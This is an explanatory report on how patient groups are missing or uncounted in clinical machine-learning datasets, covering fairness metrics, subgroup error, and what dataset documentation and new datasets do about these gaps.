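# Representation gaps in clinical machine-learning datasets and what dataset documentation does about them

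## What a clinical dataset is and what fairness means for a model trained on it

Clinical machine-learning models are computer programs that estimate, from a patient's data, the probability that the patient has a disease or will develop one. Doctors use them to read scans, to spot patients whose condition is about to worsen and to decide whom to call in for further tests. Developers derive a model's rules from the records of past patients rather than writing them by hand. Those records contain few or no patients from some groups, and the model may therefore make more mistakes on people in those groups. A group here means patients who share a characteristic such as sex, age, ethnicity, skin tone, disability, income or place of care.

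### What the records contain

A clinical dataset can be a table of blood results, a folder of knee X-rays, a set of heart-sound recordings or a mixture. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual names for its parts. Features are the measurable properties that a model takes as input. Labels are the annotations attached to each record, often a clinical outcome, and are the answers the model learns from. Attributes are characteristics of the person, such as age, sex or ethnicity. Metadata describe the other data, for instance by recording which X-ray machine produced an image. These categories overlap, since age, for example, is an attribute and very often a feature too.

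One example is an intensive-care dataset from the Inselspital, a hospital in Bern. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built on it that warns of circulatory failure up to 12 hours ahead. The records run from January 2008 to June 2016 and include monitor readings, laboratory values, medications, the reason for admission, age and gender. They don't include ethnicity or socio-economic status, so the team could not compare the model's performance across ethnic or socio-economic groups. The records also have no column for circulatory failure, so the team constructed that label from two measurements, a high lactate level in the blood and a low arterial pressure, which clinicians approved as a stand-in.

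Training repeats three steps. The model produces a probability for each patient, a formula scores how far that probability is from the label, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the average score. The average covers all patients in the training data, so a large group dominates it, and the standard procedure does not check smaller groups separately.

### Training, test and target populations

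The patients in the training data are rarely the patients on whom the finished model will be used. Developers measure how well the model works on a third group, the test population, because performance on the training data overstates how well it works. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, demonstrated this with 20,207 patients from a trauma trial. They built models to predict death in hospital and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A model developed on all the patients scored 0.815. Models developed on small samples, and scored on those same samples, ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

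Internal validation removes most of this optimism by testing the model on patients from the same source who were left out of training, or by resampling the data to similar effect. It does not help with a group that the source rarely treats, because that group will be as scarce in the test data as in the training data. External validation uses patients from another place, period or setting. Collins and colleagues warn that datasets chosen because they are available often give a misleading picture of how well a model performs. The test data should represent the target population, meaning the patients for whom the model is intended. For example, a model that has passed a test in three university hospitals has not yet been tested for use in a rural clinic.

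### Measuring performance

The ADNEX model, for example, estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant before a woman has surgery. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives its full results for 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour and 460 a benign one. At the commonly recommended cut-off, a woman with an estimated probability of 10% or more counts as high risk and becomes a candidate for more extensive surgery.

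Sensitivity is the proportion of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here 414 of the 434 women with cancer, or 95%. The false negative rate is the proportion of the same patients whom the model misses, here 20 women, or just under 5%. Specificity is the proportion of patients without the disease whom the model clears, here 296 of the 460 women with benign tumours, or 64%. The low specificity follows from the 10% threshold, which means that doctors accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that treats a cancer. A higher threshold would spare some women an unnecessary operation but miss more cancers.

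The other two measures need no cut-off. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. It was 0.91 for ADNEX, and the trauma models above were scored on the same measure. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and actual outcomes. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that puts 100 people at a 20% risk of diabetes, about 20 of whom should develop it if the model is well calibrated. ADNEX's predicted risks were too low overall, as the group had 23% more cancers than they implied.

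A model can have a good AUC and very poor calibration. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the ranking of the women or the AUC. But no woman would then reach the 10% threshold, and clinicians following the model would advise all of them against extensive surgery.

### How an average hides a group

Each of these figures can be accurate for a whole test population but badly wrong for part of it. Among 1,000 patients who all have the disease, for example, 950 might come from a larger group and 50 from a smaller one.

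| | Patients with the disease | Detected | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 950 | 874 | 76 | 92% |
| Smaller group | 50 | 26 | 24 | 52% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

A buyer who sees only the bottom row would think the model performs respectably, but in the smaller group it detects the disease in only slightly more than half of the patients who have it. This problem has little effect on overall sensitivity, which would still be 87% if the model missed all 50 of these patients.

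This is why Collins and colleagues expect researchers to report subgroup performance, meaning accuracy measured separately for each patient group, wherever groups are large enough. *One Size Fits None* (2025) reports the same pattern in real models, whose performance varied with patient characteristics across several medical prediction tasks. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* points out that a strong overall AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, does not guarantee equitable performance for subgroups either.

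### Three meanings of fairness

Most people would call the model in the table unfair. They might mean that its error rates differ between groups, that it does not work well enough for one group, or that its use will widen an existing health inequality. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

Equal error rates are the easiest definition of fairness to write as a formula. "Equality of opportunity" requires the same sensitivity in every group, and "equalized odds" also requires the same rate of false alarms. Other definitions require equal calibration instead. Chakradeo and colleagues note that these metrics often contradict one another. For example, suppose a model correctly assigns patients to two levels of risk, 80% and 5%, and flags those at 80%. In one group of 1,000 people, 100 are at high risk, and the model catches 80 of the 125 who have the disease,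 a sensitivity of 64%. In another group of 1,000, 300 are at high risk, and the model catches 240 of 275, or 87%. The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but its error rates differ widely. Equalizing them would mean flagging some patients and clearing others despite correct estimates of their risk.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined the best possible model, one that returns the true probability of the outcome given the data available on each patient. They considered six simple ways in which patient groups might differ, such as in how common the disease is or how it presents. In none of the six was the model guaranteed to perform equally across groups on every measure. Larger and more representative datasets do not change this result. A difference in error rates is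 therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but it does not prove on its own that the training data included too few patients from the group with the higher error rate.

A worse problem with equality as a goal is that a developer can achieve it by making the model worse for the larger group. In the table, lowering that group's sensitivity to 52% would close the gap. The model would then miss 456 of the larger group's patients instead of 76, and no one in the smaller group would be better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They imagine a lung cancer risk model that has lower sensitivity for Black patients. The developer first reclassifies the least certain "low risk" Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Once further false alarms become unacceptable, the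 only way left to close the gap is to reclassify some white patients from high risk to low.

Software can equalize results between groups by making them worse for one group, without anyone noticing. Fairness methods usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies the equality rule, and changing the uncertain cases in both groups loses the least accuracy. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits on income and credit data, the gap closed partly because results for the better-served group got worse. The data were not medical, but the mechanism is not specific to income or credit.

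A different standard is that the model must perform adequately for every group. It must reach a minimum, say a sensitivity of 85%, in each group, but differences above that minimum are acceptable. Hoche and colleagues connect this standard with the maximin principle, under which developers choose the correction that most helps the worst-served group. A required minimum is the more useful standard for judging the effects of scarce data, because a missed diagnosis harms the patient whatever the error rate in other groups. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the minimum, and Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that there is no objective point at which extra detections stop being worth the extra false alarms.

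A model's effect on health inequalities also depends on how it is used and who has access to it. *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* (Kim, Hasan and colleagues, 2024), which sets out equity checks for hospitals and other care providers, describes how a model can pass every fairness test and still do harm. In one case, software predicted which patients would miss an appointment, and the plan was to double-book the slots of those at high risk. An assessment found that this would worsen inequities, however good the predictions were. A systematic review of 23 studies, *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, observes that a fair model may also widen inequity if only well-resourced academic centres have it.

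A model can also be more accurate than its score on historical data indicates. Doctors underdiagnose peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, in disadvantaged groups, so old records list some patients who have the disease as healthy. A model that correctly flags these patients appears to be wrong. Kim and colleagues argue that such a model could reduce the inequality despite its poor score, if the hospital properly examined every patient it flagged. Confirming this would require a trial in actual use.

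### Representation gaps: share and number

A dataset has a representation gap when a patient group is missing from it, appears in too small a number or share for the target population, or is represented only by atypical cases. The third kind is easy to overlook. For example, a dataset may include thousands of patients from a remote region and still mislead if only the region's sickest patients travelled to the hospital that kept the records.

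A group's share of a dataset is different from the number of people it contributes. A group that makes up 5% of a dataset contributes 100 people if the dataset has 2,000 patients and 10,000 if it has 200,000. The number of people limits how much a model can learn about the group and how precisely anyone can measure the model's performance on it. In the table, 26 detections among 50 patients are compatible with a true sensitivity of about 38% to 65%. With 500 patients and the same detection rate, the range would shrink to roughly 48% to 56%. Deleting records from the larger group would raise the smaller group's share without adding any information about it.

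A group's share of a dataset matters mainly relative to its share of the target population. If the model in the table is used at a hospital where the smaller group accounts for 30% of patients with the disease, overall sensitivity drops from 90% to 80% without any change to the model.

The number of patients needed depends on the task. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* describes how to estimate it by simulation. The analyst develops a model on a sample of a given size, applies it to a dataset that represents the target population, and records how much performance drops, overall and in the subgroups of concern. The analyst repeats this a thousand times before trying another sample size.

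Men made up 65% of the patients in the Bern dataset, but the model was slightly worse for them. It missed 23 more circulatory failures per 1,000 men than per 1,000 women with the same number of failures. Hoche and colleagues considered the difference small enough to be acceptable. They use a dataset's composition to decide which groups to test, since composition alone does not show where a model will fail.

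### Dataset documentation

Someone who receives only a file of images or a finished model can see none of this. Dataset documentation is any structured account of how a dataset was made, whom it contains and what it should be used for. A document of this kind that accompanies the data is often called a dataset card. Alderman and colleagues say its purpose is to let potential users decide whether a dataset suits their needs. Their consensus project, STANDING Together, drew input from more than 350 people in 58 countries and produced 29 recommendations, 18 of them on what such documentation should contain. A card adds no patients to a dataset, so it can help patients only if practitioners (the people who select data for, build, buy or approve clinical models) read it and act on it. The central question about dataset documentation is whether they do so, by choosing other data, testing the model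 on the neglected group or rejecting the model.

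## How patient groups go missing from health datasets

Before a patient's record can help train a model, the patient has to see a doctor and the clinic has to store the record digitally. The people who assemble the dataset then have to include the record, and the developers who download the dataset have to keep it. Each step excludes some patients. Those who remain can still be impossible to count by group, because many datasets don't record group membership.

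### From the patient to the dataset

Some people go missing before any record exists. A person who never sees an eye specialist has no retinal photograph to collect, and Alderman and colleagues point out that barriers to care keep underserved groups out of datasets drawn from everyday practice. Other people have only partial records. Papanicolaou, Perdikeas and Jones mention two such groups in *Empowering AI assisted clinical drug development* (2026): patients who use several providers on separate networks, and patients without the digital access that telehealth and online records require. They write about data for drug trials and don't measure how many people each cause excludes.

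Patients treated at poorly equipped sites can also go missing from datasets. Hospitals with little money may lack the infrastructure to prepare data for others, which can leave out whole regions. The work also takes staff time. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging* that someone has to work through the rules on data use, convert the files to a usable format and label the images, often long after the appointment. Their team identified 140 datasets of eye images but could download only 94. Another 27 were open in theory, but the links were broken or nobody answered the request. Only five of the 94 were known to include images from primary care, so the datasets probably also include few people whose eye disease never took them to a hospital.

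Some datasets leave a group out on purpose. UK Biobank, a large British research collection, excludes children, as Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) report in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*. BraTS, a recurring competition to outline brain tumours on scans, used only adult patients from 2012 to 2022 and added children's tumours in 2023. Such an exclusion may suit the original study, but it becomes a representation gap when other developers reuse the data for a model whose target population includes the excluded patients.

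Refused consent is harder to trace. Papanicolaou and colleagues report that people from different backgrounds differ considerably in how willing they are to share electronic health records, so a dataset that depends on individual consent may lose more patients from some groups than from others. Some datasets don't require individual consent. For example, the review board at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston waived it for MIMIC-CXR, a widely used collection of chest X-rays. Only 20 of the 94 eye datasets came with any information on whether patients were asked for consent, which makes the effect of refusals almost impossible to estimate.

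Developers remove more patients when they clean the data. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) treated every sex entry other than male or female as missing, including the "O" in PadChest, a Spanish X-ray dataset. Its copy of CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, already lacked 39,323 images because the label for at least one of five findings was uncertain. *AI alignment in medical imaging*, a study of hidden bias, kept only patients labelled Asian, Black or white to balance the classes and stabilise training. This is a sensible technical reason, but it means the study cannot measure bias against anyone else.

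A filter unrelated to demographics can still change which patients remain in a dataset. Women make up 41% of CheXpert as described in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, but only 34% of the subset used in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which was limited to a single X-ray view and six findings. Patients usually have to be well enough to stand for that view, so the filter also selects for milder illness.

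Patient losses add up quickly over the steps of a study. *Macula- Versus Disc-Centered Fundus Photography* reports how many people were left after each step of one study that used AlzEye, a research cohort of patients from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

| Step | Patients left |
|---|---|
| Original cohort | 353,157 |
| Had retinal imaging | 154,830 |
| Had two types of photograph taken on the same day | 6,571 |
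| Photographs passed an automated quality check | 5,895 |

Fewer than 2% of the cohort remained. The quality check removed about one in ten of the patients who reached it. It probably removed older people more often than younger ones, because cataracts blur retinal photographs. Of the remaining image pairs, 20.2% had no ethnicity recorded.

A dataset can also keep patients but lose their demographic information. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, the original publication on DRISHTI-GS, a glaucoma dataset, described patients aged 40 to 80 at an Indian eye hospital, with roughly equal numbers of men and women. The public files contain measurements and outlines of the optic nerve head, but no usable demographic data. MIMIC-CXR also comes without age or sex. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), researchers linked its X-rays to the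 hospital's clinical records and recovered sex and age for 94.6% of 60,547 patients, but race or ethnicity for only 79.0%. They caution that the unmatched patients may differ from the rest. A second dataset, IU X-ray from Indiana, has no public demographic breakdown.

Information about patients can also be lost when public datasets are repackaged into new ones. Of the 180 public imaging datasets that Erdman and colleagues reviewed, 16 contained data from earlier public datasets, and eight of those 16 left out patient ages that the earlier datasets had included. The developers of MedSAM, a general model for outlining structures in medical images, combined 26 public datasets into nearly 1.6 million training examples without any information on age distribution. Erdman and colleagues traced the sources and estimated that 14 of the 8,508 patients were children.

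### Patients who are present but uncounted

A single catch-all category can obscure which patients a dataset includes. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) uses a dataset of brain scans from the New York area. It gives demographic data for only 155,064 of the 282,693 patients, because the hospital's record and imaging systems were not synchronized for the rest. About a third of those with demographic data, 52,425 people, are listed as "Excluded / Other / Unknown / Refused", more than twice the number of Black and Asian patients combined. The category includes members of small ethnic groups, people who declined to answer, and people whose ethnicity is unknown, so the true proportion of Black patients could in principle be anywhere between 9% and 43%. The table also has no category for Hispanic patients, although they are one of the largest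 groups in New York.

"Other" is a common label for people who answered a question but didn't fit the listed categories. *A Datasheet for the INSIGHT Moorfields Cornea Anterior Segment Dataset (CADMUS)* describes a set of corneal images in which "Other Ethnic Groups" make up 24.9% of patients, more than Asian (19.6%) or Black (13.4%) patients. A developer could not use the ethnicity field to test a model on, say, Arab or Latin American Londoners. Named categories can also be too broad. Papanicolaou and colleagues warn that "Asian American" covers groups with different health risks.

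Sometimes a patient's recorded ethnicity is someone else's guess. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, a study of 1,054 chest X-rays, the investigators assigned ethnicity by observation and put white and multiracial people into one category of 44. An observer's judgement may differ from the patient's own answer, and two hospitals may classify the same person differently. Such errors distort the recorded size of a group and make later comparisons of the model's performance between groups less reliable.

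Sex fields have a similar problem. *Diversity, inclusivity and traceability of mammography datasets* (Laws, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 254 datasets of breast images and found only one that defined whether "female" and "male" meant sex or gender. Without that definition, a transgender man who still has breast tissue might appear under either heading, so no one could find such patients to check how well a model works for them.

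Totals for single characteristics also give little information about combinations. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 patients, of whom 5,000 are women, 2,000 are over 75 and 500 belong to a particular ethnic group. If the three characteristics were unrelated, about 50 patients would be women over 75 from that group, but the same totals are possible with any number from 0 to 500. A developer with patient-level data can quickly count these patients, but a reader cannot work out the number from the published totals alone.

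### Where the data come from

Early surveys focused on geography. Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020) examined 56 studies that trained deep-learning models on data from patients in identifiable parts of the United States. Forty of the studies used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states had no patients in any of the studies. Celi and colleagues (2022) looked at clinical AI papers published in 2019 and found that more than half of the datasets came from the United States or China, with many more from the United States than from China.

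China now leads in several counts of published research. In *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a review of 390 studies, about 32% of models came from China, Taiwan or Hong Kong, 22% from the European Union and 18% from the United States. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* covers 171 studies with 209,772 patients. Of the patient cohorts with a known location, 29% were from China and 19% from the United States. Only 4.9% were from lower-middle-income countries and none from low-income ones. These surveys sampled different kinds of study, so they don't measure the size of the shift toward China, but the poorest countries are clearly still missing.

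The public data that developers reuse are still heavily American. In *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) analysed 249 competitions held between 2018 and 2023, in which teams built models for 458 tasks. Later researchers continue to use the competition datasets to train and compare models. About 70% of the tasks used data from the United States, 16% from China, 1.3% from South America and 1.0% from Africa. The median dataset came from a single hospital or other centre. A model developed on single-centre data is trained on one institution's patients and often on images from only one or two types of scanner.

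### Skin, eye, chest and breast images

Wen and colleagues (2022) reviewed 21 open dermatology datasets containing 106,950 images. Only 2,436 images came with a skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Of these, ten showed type V and one showed type VI.

In *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) combined 29 public datasets with more than 1.1 million images. They estimate that skin types V and VI account for 5.8% of the images, compared with 43.8% of patients in a worldwide baseline for dermatology visits, and that children account for 3.0%, compared with 31.2%. The 5.8% would be roughly 66,000 images, far more than Wen and colleagues found in 2022, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Wen and colleagues counted recorded skin types, whereas Gröger and colleagues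 inferred nearly all of theirs. They trained a model on the few labelled images and used it to label the rest, which raised the proportion of images with a skin type by 97 percentage points. On 150 test cases, five dermatologists agreed with the model more than with one another. This is reassuring about the model, but it also means that experts often disagree about these attributes when they have only a photograph.

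New datasets have continued to add diagnoses on pale skin, but the number of diagnoses covered on skin types V and VI has stayed close to zero. Much of the growth consists of more images of moles and common tumours on pale skin. Some supposedly separate datasets also overlap so heavily that a developer who trains on one and tests on another is in effect repeating an internal validation. Children are underrepresented partly because many of the archives focus on skin cancer, which is rare in childhood. But Gröger and colleagues also found few images of common childhood conditions such as eczema in the general collections.

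In an older review of eye-image datasets, Khan and colleagues could open 94. Of these, 34 came from Europe, 25 from Asia, 16 from North America, two from South America and one from sub-Saharan Africa. Three datasets supplied more than half of the 507,724 images. A more recent survey, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, covers the 192 datasets used to validate eye-image software on sale in Europe, Australia or the United States. They come from 31 countries, and a quarter are from low- and middle-income countries, mostly China (27 datasets) and India (15). The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because a company can test its product on patients who would never appear in an open dataset.

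The main chest X-ray collections are large but cover a narrow range of places. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* uses seven of them, with 816,183 images from Asia, Europe and North America. The only children's collection among them contributes 9,125 images and covers children only up to the age of ten. Younger adults can also be scarce. Patients under 40 make up only 6.3% of the part of PadChest analysed in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*.

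Breast imaging datasets have gained some Asian data. *Mammography datasets and artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection* (Mohideen, Prakash and Priyadharshini, 2026) lists ten datasets, none of them from Africa or Latin America. The older public datasets on the list come from Britain, the United States and Portugal. Since 2023, Vietnam has added 5,000 examinations, China 1,775 patients and India 510 images. Laws and colleagues found that 190 of the 254 mammography datasets in the literature were private and that outsiders could obtain only 28. This limits what any survey of public data can establish, because a company may have trained its product on a private collection that is much more varied, or narrower. A hospital considering the product usually has no way to inspect that collection.

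### Intensive care and children

Intensive care research relies on a small number of databases because few hospitals release such detailed records. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning* uses five, from the United States, Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands. One of them is the Bern dataset, which has no ethnicity field. Together they hold about 330,000 stays, 77% of them American. Most of the American stays come from a database that covers 208 hospitals, so it is far more varied than data from a single university hospital would be. The five are one team's selection and don't cover all intensive care data, but all of them come from rich countries.

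Children are scarce in datasets for almost every kind of imaging. Erdman and colleagues could estimate the proportion of children in 117 of their 180 datasets, where they counted 4,558 patients aged 17 or under among 489,743 (0.9%). By comparison, children had about 4% of all imaging examinations in seven American healthcare systems. Because cancer datasets contain more adults, the team repeated the count without those datasets, and the proportion rose only to 1.1%.

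Children's images are scarce and come from very few sources. For every child's image, there were six adult images in ultrasound, 47 in X-ray and 302 in CT. A single dataset supplied all the children's ultrasound images. Another supplied 70% of the children's X-rays, but it was made for estimating the age of bones and would be of little use for developing a children's pneumonia model. The overall percentage therefore understates the shortage for many tasks. The same team tested adult-trained models on healthy children and found that the younger the child was, the more often the models wrongly reported an enlarged heart.

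### Questions used to test language models

Health datasets also include benchmarks, which developers use to test language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a method for scoring the model's written answers. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,707 consumer health questions from six public benchmarks. Some came from search engines and medical forums, and others from simulated conversations or fitness tracker data. The team used a language model, GPT-5.2, to sort the questions by age group, condition and purpose. Two physicians checked a sample of 80 and judged 97% of the labels reasonable.

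Only 4.6% of the questions referred to someone over 65 and 6.4% to a child, although Americans over 65 visit doctors' offices more than three times as often as those aged 18 to 44. English was the language of 96.4% of the questions. Malaria appeared in 39 questions and tuberculosis in 25, although the two diseases together kill more than 1.8 million people a year, mostly in poorer countries. People in a mental health crisis were also nearly absent. Suicidal thoughts came up in 73 questions, but only nine of these were in the newest benchmarks, which include simulated conversations with a chatbot.

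The 4.6% figure measures how often a benchmark tests whether a model adapts its advice to old age, for instance to a patient who takes six other medicines. It is not the proportion of older people among those who asked, because an 80-year-old who asks about a painkiller without giving her age counts as a standard adult. Rajkomar and colleagues don't claim that models answer questions involving old age badly, but they argue that a high overall score provides almost no evidence either way.

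### Datasets built to fill the gaps

One response is to collect data where little exists. *BRSET* describes a dataset of 16,266 retinal photographs from 8,524 Brazilian patients, available to researchers through PhysioNet, an online repository of medical data. It is a substantial addition for a continent that supplied only two of the 94 open datasets in the 2021 review, although it is not balanced by sex, with women accounting for 61.8% of the images. Even a large dataset can have few examples of the cases a developer needs. Only 657 of the images show diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes, and 127 of these show the severe stage that precedes the growth of abnormal blood vessels. Splitting those 127 by sex and age would leave at most a few dozen images per group.

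A second approach is to pool data across countries. Global RETFound is a general model for eye images that developers can adapt to specific diseases. Moorfields and University College London developed its predecessor, RETFound, in 2023 and trained it on 1.6 million images. For the new version, they worked with universities in Singapore and Hong Kong and gathered photographs from Africa, the Middle East, the Americas, Asia, Oceania, Europe and the Caucasus, as Eye on Optics reports in *Global AI model to tackle health inequity*. This is a far wider range than any single hospital could provide. How balanced the dataset is depends on how many patients each region contributed and who they were, since all of a country's data can come from one university clinic in its capital.

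Some developers generate the missing images instead. In *SCGAN-generated skin-tone-balanced extension of the HAM10000 dataset for fairer dermatological AI*, Kabir (2026) produced 10,000 artificial images of skin lesions, half on medium skin and half on dark skin, to extend HAM10000, a standard set of skin images in which dark skin is rare. Such images cost little to make and pose much less of a privacy problem than real photographs, but they add no patients. The diagnoses appear in the same proportions as in HAM10000, so a condition common on dark skin but absent from the original is also absent from the extension.

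## How too few patients of a group lead to errors for that group

A shortage of patients from one group can cause errors at several points in building a model. During training, the group has little effect on the average performance that training optimizes, and the model gets few examples of how disease looks in its members. Developers then choose a cut-off that suits the larger groups. A test set with few of the group's patients is unlikely to reveal the problem.

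### Little weight in the average

Training lowers a model's average loss over all patients, where the loss is the penalty for a prediction that is far from the label. Suppose for simplicity that the loss counts errors, and that a training set has 10,000 patients from a larger group and 400 from a smaller one. If an adjustment to the model would correct 100 errors in the larger group and cause 80 new ones in the smaller group, the training algorithm makes that change because there are 20 fewer errors overall. The larger group's error rate falls by one percentage point, while the smaller group's rises by 20.

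This trade-off arises only when no single rule suits both groups. A large neural network can often learn a separate rule for each, so the smaller group's low weight in training is probably a bigger problem for simple models, such as a risk score with ten variables.

Developers can give a small group more weight. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard method, importance weighting, which multiplies each patient's loss by the group's share of the target population divided by its share of the training data. If the 400 patients came from a group that makes up 20% of the target population, each would count about five times. The average then reflects the right population but becomes less stable, because a mislabelled or unusual patient also counts five times. Another method concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. In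 experiments on several datasets, including skin images, such methods helped less than a better mix of patients did, and they helped most when one group was almost absent from the training data.

### Few cases to learn from

Weighting adds no information about a group, and some things about a group can only be learned from its own members. Rolf and colleagues analyze a simple model in which two groups differ only in their baseline. A medical example might be a blood marker that rises by the same amount with disease in everyone but has a higher normal level in one group. Every patient's data help the model estimate the rise, but only data from that group help it estimate the group's normal level. Uncertainty about that level adds roughly 1/n of the unavoidable squared error, where n is the number of training patients from the group. This is about 25% with four patients and 1% with 100.

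Most differences between groups are harder for a model to learn than a single baseline. A skin cancer can differ in colour, contrast and position on the body, and the model needs examples of each variation. The number of patients with the disease also matters more than the total number of patients. If 5% of the 400 patients in the smaller group have a disease, the model has 20 cases to learn from. If the disease has several forms, those cases might include only two or three patients with a given form, or none.

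*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review from October 2026, reports that the best algorithm in a 2019 skin-image competition had a balanced accuracy (average accuracy across diagnoses) of 82.0% on familiar kinds of images but 58.8% on a dataset closer to everyday practice. Diagnoses absent from the training data were particularly difficult. The same problem can affect a patient group if the dataset has no examples of a diagnosis in that group, even if it covers the diagnosis well in everyone else.

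### A cut-off chosen on other patients

A model can rank a group's patients correctly and still miss most of their disease. For example, it might usually give cancers a score of about 0.6 in the larger group but only 0.4 in the smaller group, whose cancers look less like the typical training example. A developer who wants the best cut-off for the whole test set might choose 0.5, which would catch most cancers in the larger group but few in the smaller one.

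A lower cut-off for the smaller group would catch more of its sick patients without flagging healthy ones, provided that the healthy patients score lower still. To find that cut-off, the developer needs to know which patients belong to the group and have enough of them to see where their scores lie. In many of the datasets that lack demographic information, the developer cannot tell who belongs to the group, and so cannot see where its scores lie.

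A model can fail on a small group with little effect on its overall accuracy. Separate results for the group would reveal the problem, but if the test set includes only a few dozen patients from that group, a developer could dismiss a bad result as chance.

### A formula for a group's error

Rolf and colleagues propose a formula for how the error in a group depends on the make-up of the training data:

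error ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n_g | Number of training patients from the group |
| n | Total number of training patients, including the group |
| σ² | Size of the part of the error that only the group's own patients can reduce |
| p | How quickly that part shrinks as n_g grows |
| τ² | Size of the part that patients from any group can reduce |
| q | How quickly that part shrinks as n grows |
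| δ | Floor, the error that remains however many patients the dataset has |

Each group has its own σ, τ and δ. In the simplest version, p and q are the same for all groups, and the formula applies only to groups with some minimum number of patients. If group membership makes no difference to the prediction, σ is zero and only the total number of patients matters. If developers build a separate model for each group, τ is zero and patients from other groups do not help. The floor δ covers errors that more patients would not fix, for instance because the labels are wrong more often in that group.

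In a simplified example with invented numbers, σ² is 2, p is ½, τ is zero and δ is 0.10. A group's error is then 0.10 + 2/√n, where n is now the number of patients from that group.

| Training patients from the group | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.10 + 2/20 | 20% |
| 1,600 | 0.10 + 2/40 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 + 2/100 | 12% |

A group with 400 patients has an error of 20%, compared with 12% for a group with 10,000. Adding 1,200 patients lowers the smaller group's error to 15%, but would lower the larger group's only to 11.9%. Neither group's error can fall below 10%. The smaller group would need a total of 10,000 patients to match the larger one.

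Because returns diminish in this way, a dataset that mirrors the population often doesn't give the lowest average error across that population. Rolf and colleagues prove that if groups differ only in size, the mix with the lowest average error gives small groups more than their share of the population. In the invented example, suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and the developer can collect data on 10,000 patients. A proportional dataset includes 1,000 patients from the group, and the group's error is 16.3%. The best mix includes about 1,900, which lowers the group's error to 14.6% and raises everyone else's only from 12.1% to 12.2%. The average error for the whole population falls very slightly.

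Real data fit the formula only loosely. Rolf and colleagues trained models to separate benign from malignant skin lesions, varying the mix of patients aged 55 or over and younger patients. Overall performance fell sharply when older patients made up less than about 20% of the training images. The fitted values suggested that training on images of older patients improved predictions for younger ones, but that images of younger patients did little to improve predictions for older ones. The estimate of p for the older group was 0.20, much lower than the ½ in the example, so halving the avoidable error would take 32 times as many patients instead of four times as many.

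Rolf and colleagues warn against relying on exact values like these, since quite different values can fit the same results. They also tried using the formula to choose the best mix of two genres for a set of 40,000 book reviews, based on a pilot sample of 5,000. Over ten repeats, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%. The formula helps explain why small groups gain most from extra patients, but a hospital could not safely use it to decide how many to recruit.

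### Chest X-rays of women and men

In the best-known experiment on the effect of a group's share of the training data, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained models to recognise 14 chest conditions on X-rays (*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, 2020). They varied the proportion of women in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. The total number of images and the number showing each disease stayed the same, so neither could explain a difference in the results. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random selections of patients.

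Models trained only on men performed worse on women than models trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. This held for three types of neural network and two large American datasets. Even when a quarter of the training images came from the minority sex, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced dataset. Each selection from the main dataset contained 48,568 images, so a group can be underrepresented even when it has thousands of images.

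Training on a balanced dataset did not detectably reduce performance for either sex compared with training only on patients of that sex. This fits the idea of diminishing returns, since replacing half of a very large group removes little information about it. The model also learns something useful from the other sex's X-rays.

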